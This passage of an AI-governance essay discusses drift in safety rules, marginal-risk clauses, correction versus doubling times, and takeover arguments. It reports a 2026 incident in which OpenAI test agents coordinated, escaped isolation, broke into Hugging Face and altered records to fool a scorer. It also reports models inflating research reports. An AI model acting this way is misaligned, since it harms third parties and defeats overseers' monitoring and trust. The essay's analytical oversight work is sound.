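A new release can't show what such a model would do with that access, because a member of the public who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gives it no opportunity to explore other people's computers. When OpenAI replayed some of its long-task model's earlier misbehaviour under new safeguards, it found that they caught considerably more of it and that the actions they missed were minor. In one case OpenAI described, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began to explore other machines belonging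 to the employee who had started the task. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to enter colleagues' machines.

Safeguards can also differ between public and internal use. OpenAI believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the July break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. If that is right, years of safe public use would have given no warning of it. A model's users inside a company are also few, technically skilled and keen to get results, so they may tolerate behaviour that would alarm an outsider. And public users mostly don't ask a model to help train its successor, a task in which a subtle fault could spread to later models.

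OpenAI has therefore begun to require safety checks earlier in development. Its safety overview for Astra describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, including its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company admits that it can't yet make this documentation as rigorous as that used in aviation or nuclear power.

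In November 2026, OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and acknowledged there that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research tasks, staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

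The order may take much longer to arrive. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. If a problem doesn't trigger an automatic stop, about an hour could pass before the 35 seconds begin.

Outsiders can supply some of the scrutiny that public release would otherwise provide. In November, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for access, conflicts of interest, how disputes are settled and when the assessors may publish. The assessors can examine models that the public will never use, and unlike employees, they don't depend on the company for a career. But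 OpenAI invited them and still decides whether to act on their findings.

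## How can a series of acceptable steps lead to an unacceptable result?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. NASA had known for four years that the gas sometimes damaged these rings. It had flown the shuttle 24 times before this launch, and every crew had returned safely.

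The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, retraced the steps to the launch and concluded that it was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually accept a fault that their own standards once ruled out. In this case, the design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. The table lists the main events, most of them from the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

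| Flight | What happened to the rings | How NASA and its contractor responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas eroded a main ring by about a fifth of its thickness | Ran tests, thought they understood the cause, and kept flying |
| 10th, February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints | Calculated the worst likely erosion, found that a ring would still seal, and accepted damage within that limit |
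| 12th, August 1984 | Some gas got past a main ring | Accepted it, because the amount was small and there was a backup ring |
| 15th, January 1985 | Much more gas got past, with the joint at about 12°C | Blamed record cold, which they did not expect again soon |
| 17th, April 1985 | In another type of joint, a main ring failed and gas eroded the backup | Formally barred further launches, then waived the bar for every flight |
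| 25th, January 1986 | Both rings failed, with the joint at about −2°C | |

Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't alarm the engineers. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which suggested to the engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual conditions that they thought it unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget didn't allow a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

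Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch but, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature. The link was clear across all 23 flights from which NASA had recovered the boosters. In the type of joint that later failed, gas had damaged rings on all four flights with the joint below 18°C, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones.

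### Why work moves towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a general explanation in which all the ways of doing a job form an area with three edges. Crossing the first edge bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from exhaustion, so both push it towards an accident. They feel cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see the third edge until they have crossed it.

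Several layers of protection can make that edge harder to see. Suppose an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in a hundred. The chance of an accident is then one in a million each time something goes wrong. If staff neglect one safeguard until it no longer works, the chance rises a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand. But even if something goes wrong a thousand times a year, the organisation still has about a 90 percent chance of a year without an accident. People will reasonably conclude that the neglected safeguard made little difference.

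Rasmussen applied the idea to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ferry's design, loads, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working hours. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how their decision would combine with the others. He argued that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another would probably have caused an accident later.

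An AI company could move the same way. One team might relax a filter that annoyed customers, another might shorten a test, and a third might give agents wider access, each relying on the other two safeguards. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and test runs in which its models used tools. It widened the monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, because they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin, as drivers do when they go faster in a car with better brakes. He preferred to find the limit of safe operation, make it visible, and let people practise working near it. This is hard for AI because nobody has proven how quickly safety falls as capability rises.

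### Adding up marginal risks

Rules based on marginal risk can let total risk drift upward even if everyone follows them. Suppose the original risk is 100 and each of ten releases adds 5. The total rises to 150, but a developer that compares each model only with the last will see the increases shrink, from 5 percent for the first release to about 3.4 percent for the tenth. If each release instead adds 5 percent to the risk of the one before, the total reaches about 163. If the developer's tests are accurate only to within 10 percent, it can't tell any of these steps from no change.

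Companies can together add a large risk even if each adds almost nothing on its own. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Some courts would nevertheless hold all five liable.

Several companies' safety frameworks contain a version of this reasoning. Meta's 2025 framework places a model at the "critical" level only if some catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would strictly meet that test. Microsoft and Amazon assess what a model adds to the tools already available. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with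 weaker security.

OpenAI's clause on lowering its safeguards when a rival's are weaker has the most conditions. OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If every company followed this rule, none would have weaker safeguards than the least careful company, but that company would set the level for the rest. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own.

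The companies have a serious reason for such clauses, since a safeguard that delays one company by a year without protecting anyone is hard to defend. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused alone, they would lose their ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A company's safeguards can still protect people when a rival's are weaker. Some attackers won't know which model has the weakest safeguards, and others may do more harm by using two models together than with either alone. A company may also misjudge its rival's model, since it can be unsure even about its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it said it was still working out whether the model needed them.

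### A policy that changed in steps

Anthropic has published a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can trace one set of safety rules over almost three years. These are some of the ways the company loosened them.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months of improvements to a trained model, instead of three, could pass before a full assessment | Frequent assessments left too little time for thorough ones |
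| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic could lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones; earlier, only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments | Its own addition to the risk would be small |
| 2.2, May 2025 | One security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers didn't depend on theft |
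| 3.0, February 2026 | The unconditional promise to pause ended | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, see the complete risk reports | Some of the information is too sensitive to share widely |

Each reason is plausible, and someone who compared each version only with the previous one might find little to object to. But over the whole period, Anthropic moved from promising to pause unless it could make its own models safe to promising, in most circumstances, to explain why it was going ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar promises. That answers the charge of bad faith, but a policy offers little protection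 against drift if the company it binds can rewrite it.

The comparison with the O-rings also has limits. The erosion was physical damage, while a looser rule doesn't prove that any model became more dangerous. Anthropic also tightened other rules over the same period. It added new danger thresholds in March 2025, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the company's directors, request outside reviews. The board and the trust must now both approve the risk report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Comparison with rivals can raise standards as well as lower them. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

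OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are good evidence that drift isn't inevitable, but they followed a break-in and a test result that would be hard to dismiss. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious faults, so the harder test is whether a company will stop for a small, ambiguous problem that has not yet caused harm.

### Losing influence without a decisive event

Drift can also affect a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has good reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, that reason weakens.

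In this argument, competition keeps the process moving. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that refuses to, so companies that resist tend to disappear. Voters could ask the state to step in, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of those profits to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less need to listen to its citizens, and AI would give it new ways to influence what they believe. None of this requires an AI system that seeks power or any single great advance.

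NASA's managers could have grounded the shuttle on any morning before the accident. A gradual loss of economic and political influence is harder to reverse, and becomes more so each year, because the people losing influence are also losing the means to stop the process.

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The usual view treats this risk as decisive, as when the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh adds a second type, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such harms as weakening society's resilience until some event triggers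 a catastrophe. For example, a financial shock that a healthy country would survive might bring down one where few people trust the news, the courts or each other.

Anthropic's four danger thresholds cover two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons, possible sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A company could stay below all four while its customers handed one decision after another to AI systems, so gates based on these thresholds would not stop the handover.

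*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Developing AI takes chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers. Mass unemployment could halt progress through strikes, bans or a collapse in demand while people still have some power. The assumption of uninterrupted progress is a real weakness in the forecast, but a society that needs a collapse to correct its course has not been governing itself by small, reversible steps.

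Another reply is that political influence doesn't depend only on work. Retired people have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote and own property. Norway remained a democracy after oil began to pay for much of its government, while many other oil states never became democratic. Norway already had strong institutions when the money arrived, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before the income from AI becomes large. AI might also help ordinary people understand laws, organise and check what officials tell them.

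There is little direct evidence for either side yet. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, but that a broader loss of influence is only a possibility, which nobody has measured. Supervisors keep their influence if they can tell when the AI is wrong and have the power to stop it. The Claude Code testers who let most of the dangerous commands through had that power but seldom used it. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) nevertheless say people should prepare now. If correction becomes harder each year, they are right not to wait for proof.

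### Keeping track of the total

The simplest remedy is to compare every step with a fixed reference as well as with the previous step. In the example with ten releases, a limit of 20 percent above the original risk would stop the developer after the fourth. Similarly, when assessing whether a model could replace rare weapons expertise, Anthropic suggests comparing the result with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed reference goes out of date as defences improve and other dangerous tools spread. Its owner will sometimes need to replace it, and should then publish comparisons with both the old and new references so that the change doesn't hide earlier increases in risk.

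A moving reference can also work if it moves only towards safety. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this principle can use last year's trains as its standard without risk drifting upwards, because the rule forbids even small increases. The trouble with marginal risk in AI comes from tolerating small increases and from choosing the riskiest product on sale as the standard.

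A cumulative risk budget allows increases but limits their sum. With a budget of 20 above the original 100, a developer could take four steps of 5 and would then have to reduce some existing risk before taking a fifth. This gives it a reason to make old products safer. Budgets work badly when nobody can measure what they limit. If each step adds 8 instead of 5, the developer will have added 32 when it thinks it has added 20. Giving each company its own budget also fails to control the total, since six companies with 20 each could add 120. Budgets are most useful for things people can count, such as how much money agents can spend or how many can act without approval.

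Reviewing the whole series of steps can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single decisions, as the O-ring temperatures show. Each of Anthropic's regular risk reports must list notable changes in the company's safeguards since the previous report and reconsider some earlier decisions in light of new information. Comparing only with the previous report would repeat the problem of judging each step only against the one before, so each review should also compare current safeguards with those in the first report.

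Reviewers need their own evidence. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before every launch, but Vaughan found that these reviews relied on the project engineers' analysis and so confirmed their conclusions. The internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and couldn't run independent tests, and the outside safety panel visited too rarely. After the accident NASA reorganised its safety work but left much of this dependence in place. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to falling foam, another problem it had grown used to.

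Outside reviewers can disagree with the AI companies they review. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. However, Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only for highly capable models whose reports the company has heavily redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and urges it to do so next time.

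Permissions can be set to expire by default. An agent's right to edit files, for example, might lapse after 90 days unless someone shows that it still meets the original standard. NASA's bar on launches had a similar purpose, but a manager waived it before flight after flight. To keep renewals from becoming routine in the same way, the rules should require new evidence and the agreement of someone who didn't approve the last one, and they could limit the number of renewals without a full review. Permissions also need to expire quickly at first, because after several years a company may have dismissed the people who used to do the work, and letting the permission lapse would then shut down the service.

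Nobody tracks how these steps add up across society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for better data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen human influence, all of which will take years to develop. Smaller organizations could start sooner by measuring what they can still do without AI. A city that uses AI to plan its bus routes could have its staff plan them without it for one week a year and record how long the task takes. If it takes two days in the first year and nobody can finish it in the fifth, the city will know that it can no longer go back to planning routes without AI.

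## When do risks move too fast for step-by-step correction?

A city that checks once a year whether its staff can still plan bus routes may learn of a problem a year late. That hardly matters if skills fade over a decade, but a year is far too long for a danger that doubles every few months. Step-by-step correction therefore depends on how two times compare. One is the correction time, T, from the start of a harm until a remedy takes effect. The other is the doubling time, D, in which the danger becomes twice as large if nobody acts. Before the remedy works, the danger grows by a factor of

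2^(T/D)

Suppose T is 18 months, the time most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft American law, would take to start. A danger that doubles every 6 months will be 8 times as large by the time the remedy works, and one that doubles every 4 months will be about 23 times as large.

| Correction time | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months |
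|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times | 512 times |

If people can bear a danger four times as large as today's, their safety margin is four, and the correction time T must be less than twice the danger's doubling time D. They then have less than a year to correct a danger that doubles every 6 months, and less than 8 months if it doubles every 4. Raising the margin from four to eight adds only one doubling time to this limit. Halving the correction time helps much more when growth is fast, because it reduces the growth during correction to its square root. A danger that would have grown 23-fold grows less than fivefold.

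Most of the damage also comes late. If the rate of harm doubles three times before a remedy takes effect, about 57 percent of the total harm occurs during the last doubling, so a remedy that took effect one doubling time sooner would prevent that share.

The formula describes the early growth of a danger, when a quick remedy is most valuable. The doubling eventually stops, for example because a fraud runs out of victims or a computer attack runs out of machines it can reach.

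### Which quantities in AI are doubling?

The best-known doubling is in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over all its data and 130.8 days since 2023. By October 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. At that rate, task length becomes about 19 times as long in 18 months, or 11 to 39 times across the interval. The world's computing capacity for AI doubles every 7 months, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. At that rate, capacity becomes about 6 times as large in 18 months.

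Neither figure measures danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length measures difficulty. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different levels of ability. It also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the newest models have no published figure.

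The harm a model can do also depends on its safeguards, what people give it access to, how many copies are running and how well its targets defend themselves. If banks improve their checks as fast as criminals improve their tools, losses may stay level while the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles. But danger can also grow faster than task length. If a damaging attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, a model that goes from completing 12-hour tasks to 24-hour tasks can now carry it out, so its power to do harm much more than doubles.

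METR's work gives two other reasons to worry that correction may come too late. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent that works four times as fast could finish an attack in 4 hours that would take a person 16. METR also usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a single model.

### Is AI shortening the doubling time?

If AI helped build its successors well enough to cut a doubling time from 6 months to 3, growth over 18 months would rise from 8-fold to 64-fold. Experts disagree about how likely this is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expected automated research to accelerate AI rapidly and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

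Anthropic has published some of the strongest evidence that AI development is accelerating. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a test in which models rerun published research using the original code and data. Their success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

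AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by as much. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, projects would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. That is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic in October. AI also helps with work that people still lead, which would raise the figure.

Google DeepMind reported much less acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's October safety report, found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.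 Both statements could be true if the effect grew during the autumn, or if AI improved the models without shortening the whole research process. The safety report is better evidence about pace because it assessed the question directly.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new way to improve an already trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method did better but still didn't match it.

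This is only one research problem, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. A company can also greatly speed up its research by automating programming and experiments while people supply the ideas. The evidence therefore suggests some acceleration at Anthropic and less at Google DeepMind, but no fully automated researcher yet.

Epoch's test also revealed a problem with using AI to speed up safety research. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their methods look more successful than they were. A safety team that relied on such reports could get results twice as fast and still take longer to reach correct conclusions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how much of their research AI does, whether it speeds up safety work as much as capabilities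 work, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test of correction time

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a set of 898 hacking problems. It had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

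| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed the service; security staff repaired it, which also erased the messages, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents created a new message board |
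| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Agents began a new attack on OpenAI's own networks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and said so publicly |

The correction time depends on when the harm began. It was 8 days counting from the break-in, 11 days from the new message board, and 68 days from the first note in May. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

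The dates also show that the slow part of the correction came before the alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests the day the alert arrived, but the team that saw the early signs in late May had useful evidence almost eight weeks earlier. The leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, so they treated the crash as an ordinary security problem and closed the weaknesses they could see. Agents found new ones and were exchanging messages again on the day the repaired service was ready.

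Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. If the number grew from one to 50 in four hours, it doubled about every 43 minutes. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

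A danger of this kind has two doubling times. The models' abilities improve over months, while trouble among agents that already have those abilities can spread within hours. A developer that reviews its models every quarter may keep up with their improving abilities and still miss trouble spreading among agents. If the trouble doubles every 43 minutes and the safety margin is a factor of four, the correction must take less than two doublings, or 86 minutes. OpenAI's later targets, which add up to about an hour, would just meet that limit.

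The main attack on Hugging Face had already faded without OpenAI stopping it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little that helped the remaining agents. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

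OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to detect. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the records that the outside investigators evaluated. The alterations were small and aimed at the scorer, but any monitor that reads only a list of an agent's actions would be vulnerable to similar alterations.

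### What if the first serious failure is the last?

The formula assumes that people can still apply the remedy when it is ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argue that one day they may not be able to. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that until an AI system could overpower humanity, a failure may be terrible, but engineers survive to learn from it. After that point, a system with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from switching it off or retraining it. T would then be infinite, and no doubling time would be long enough. Yudkowsky had earlier described the task as getting AI right on the "first critical try".

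The argument depends on the system being powerful and having goals its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think such goals are very likely, because developers train models without being able to specify or read the goals that result. They also think that good behaviour by weaker systems proves little. A model that can't win a conflict with people has a reason to cooperate that a much stronger one would lack. If 1,000 independent trials of weak systems produce no serious failure, the failure rate in those conditions is probably below about 0.3 percent, but this result puts no upper bound on the failure rate of a system that could take over.

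Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't reach the probe to repair it after launch. They have lost probes even though they understand the physics well.

People who expect continuous progress reply that there will be chances to practice before the first critical try. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before a technology has an enormous effect, a slightly worse version usually has a smaller one. On this view, AI systems almost strong enough to overpower people will fail visibly before stronger ones exist. People will also have other strong systems to help defend them, so no single model will arrive in a world unprepared for it.

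Gradual progress in ability makes a surprise less likely, but it doesn't guarantee gradual warnings. A system that can judge its chances might behave well until it expects misbehavior to succeed. Early failures also help only if people fix the cause, and OpenAI's staff fixed the wrong problem on their first attempt in July.

The incident partly supports the case for rehearsals. The agents acted before they were strong enough to escape all control. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in, and they recorded their plans in reasoning that people could read afterwards. Some refused and wrote that the attack was unethical. OpenAI now has a detailed record of a failure that humanity survived easily. Still, one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

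### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about speed as well as danger. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and argue that people and institutions adapt much more slowly than either happens. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology especially slowly. If harm depends on use, D may be years even while models improve every few months.

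Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its access allows, so they trust familiar controls such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They favor policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict who may have advanced AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

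Events since then have cast the most doubt on their expectation of slow change. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of its research work rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. AI companies are unusually keen to use their own products, so the change may take much longer in hospitals or courts. But the break-in happened during a laboratory test, where slow public adoption gives no protection.

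Confidence in ordinary controls has held up better. There is some support for OpenAI's belief that its public safeguards would have prevented the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made them less likely to attack the systems around them, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI already had the tools to prevent the incident but had not used them where they were needed.

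A hundredfold reduction in danger offsets about 6.6 doublings, so how long it lasts depends on the doubling time. The danger would return to its old level in a little over two years if it doubled every 4 months, and in about 13 years if it doubled every 2 years.

### Why competitors shorten the pause

Developers could use a lead over competitors to do extra testing, but those leads are shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models narrowed in 2025, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost disappeared.

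Rival developers may shorten their pauses for testing even if neither wants to. Suppose that two developers each plan to test a new model for 12 weeks, and that releasing first is worth 10 units to either. Each week that either developer cuts adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100 units, so each loses 1 unit on average. If their pauses are equally long, each has an even chance of being first. If one then cuts a week, it is certain to be first, so it gains 5 units on average and loses only 1. Its rival then has the same reason to cut two weeks.

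This continues until neither pauses at all. Each developer again has an even chance of being first, but a disaster is now 24 percentage points more likely than at the start. If someone could enforce the original 12-week pause, both would be better off by 24.

Neither developer in this example is reckless, so appealing to a single company's conscience achieves little. A company would have a reason to keep its pause if it bore all the losses from its own accidents, or if its customers paid more for safety. Racing doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the break-in, at what it called significant cost and delay. But a pause is easier to justify after an attack on another company than after a faint warning. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that calls for an international effort to develop technical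 and governance tools.

### Can people gain enough time?

Taking slower steps lengthens D. If developers halve the pace of a danger that doubles every 4 months, it grows less than fivefold in 18 months instead of 23-fold. But everyone whose progress adds to the danger has to slow down. If the danger comes from the most capable model anywhere, one company's restraint stops helping once a rival overtakes it. Slower development also does little once an incident has started, because agents that already have the necessary skills can spread it in hours.

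Faster detection would have helped most in July, when the alert came eight days after the break-in. Its main drawback is false alarms. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would face 1,000 false alarms daily. At half an hour each, these would occupy more than 60 people full time. The company could instead let the monitor stop suspicious tasks automatically. A mistaken stop does little harm to an internal test, which staff can restart the next morning, but it could be dangerous if the agent is helping to run a hospital.

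People can also agree on remedies in advance, so they don't have to debate what to do when a warning comes. OpenAI does this with its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Such rules work best when staff can observe the trigger without first understanding its cause. A rule to stop the whole test after any unauthorised internet access could have ended the incident in late May. If the rule had applied only to "loss of control", someone would have had to recognise that control had been lost, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do in early July.

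None of these measures helps once a system can prevent people from using them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people have to halt AI development before that point. American strategists have also considered a halt. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a list of options for the United States that ranges from accelerating AI development to "a verifiable global halt to AI development above specified thresholds".

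Governments would have to order a halt long before the danger becomes critical. Suppose that a system could overpower people at a danger level of 100, that danger doubles every 4 months, and that a halt takes 6 months to work everywhere. Governments would have to order the halt when the level is about 35. If the true level might be five times the measured level, they would have to act when the measured level reaches 7, about 15 months before it would reach 100. An error of that size is realistic, since the top of the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task length was more than five times the estimate.

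If the measurements were accurate, the halt would take effect at a level of 20, about nine months sooner than necessary. People would lose nine months of medical and other benefits, and governments would find it hard to defend a halt against a danger nobody had seen. But if the measurements were five times too low and governments waited for a reading of 35, the true level would already be 175. No one knows where the threshold lies, or whether a single number can describe it, so a government can't calculate the right date. It can still shorten the 6 months by preparing in advance, such as by recording where the largest computing centres are and agreeing with other countries on how to inspect them.

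## Should AI law itself be built step by step?

Preparing for a halt, or for any quick response to a dangerous system, usually means giving someone legal powers in advance. Lawmakers then have the same difficulty as developers, because they have to write rules for systems that don't exist yet. They can pass one broad statute and adjust it, as the European Union did, or start with a narrow duty and extend it, as California and New York did. They can also build a capable regulator before asking much of companies, or ban the most dangerous development and relax the ban later.

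| Design | What it demands now | What brings stricter rules | How fast it can change | What it offers in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive statute (EU AI Act) | Bans on some uses and duties on developers of general-purpose models; duties on high-risk uses come later | A model passes a threshold, or the European Commission finds that it carries systemic risk | Thresholds fairly quickly; core definitions only by new legislation | The Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
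| Narrow laws (SB 53, RAISE) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Another vote by legislators | About a year per law so far | Urgent reports, but no power to stop a model |
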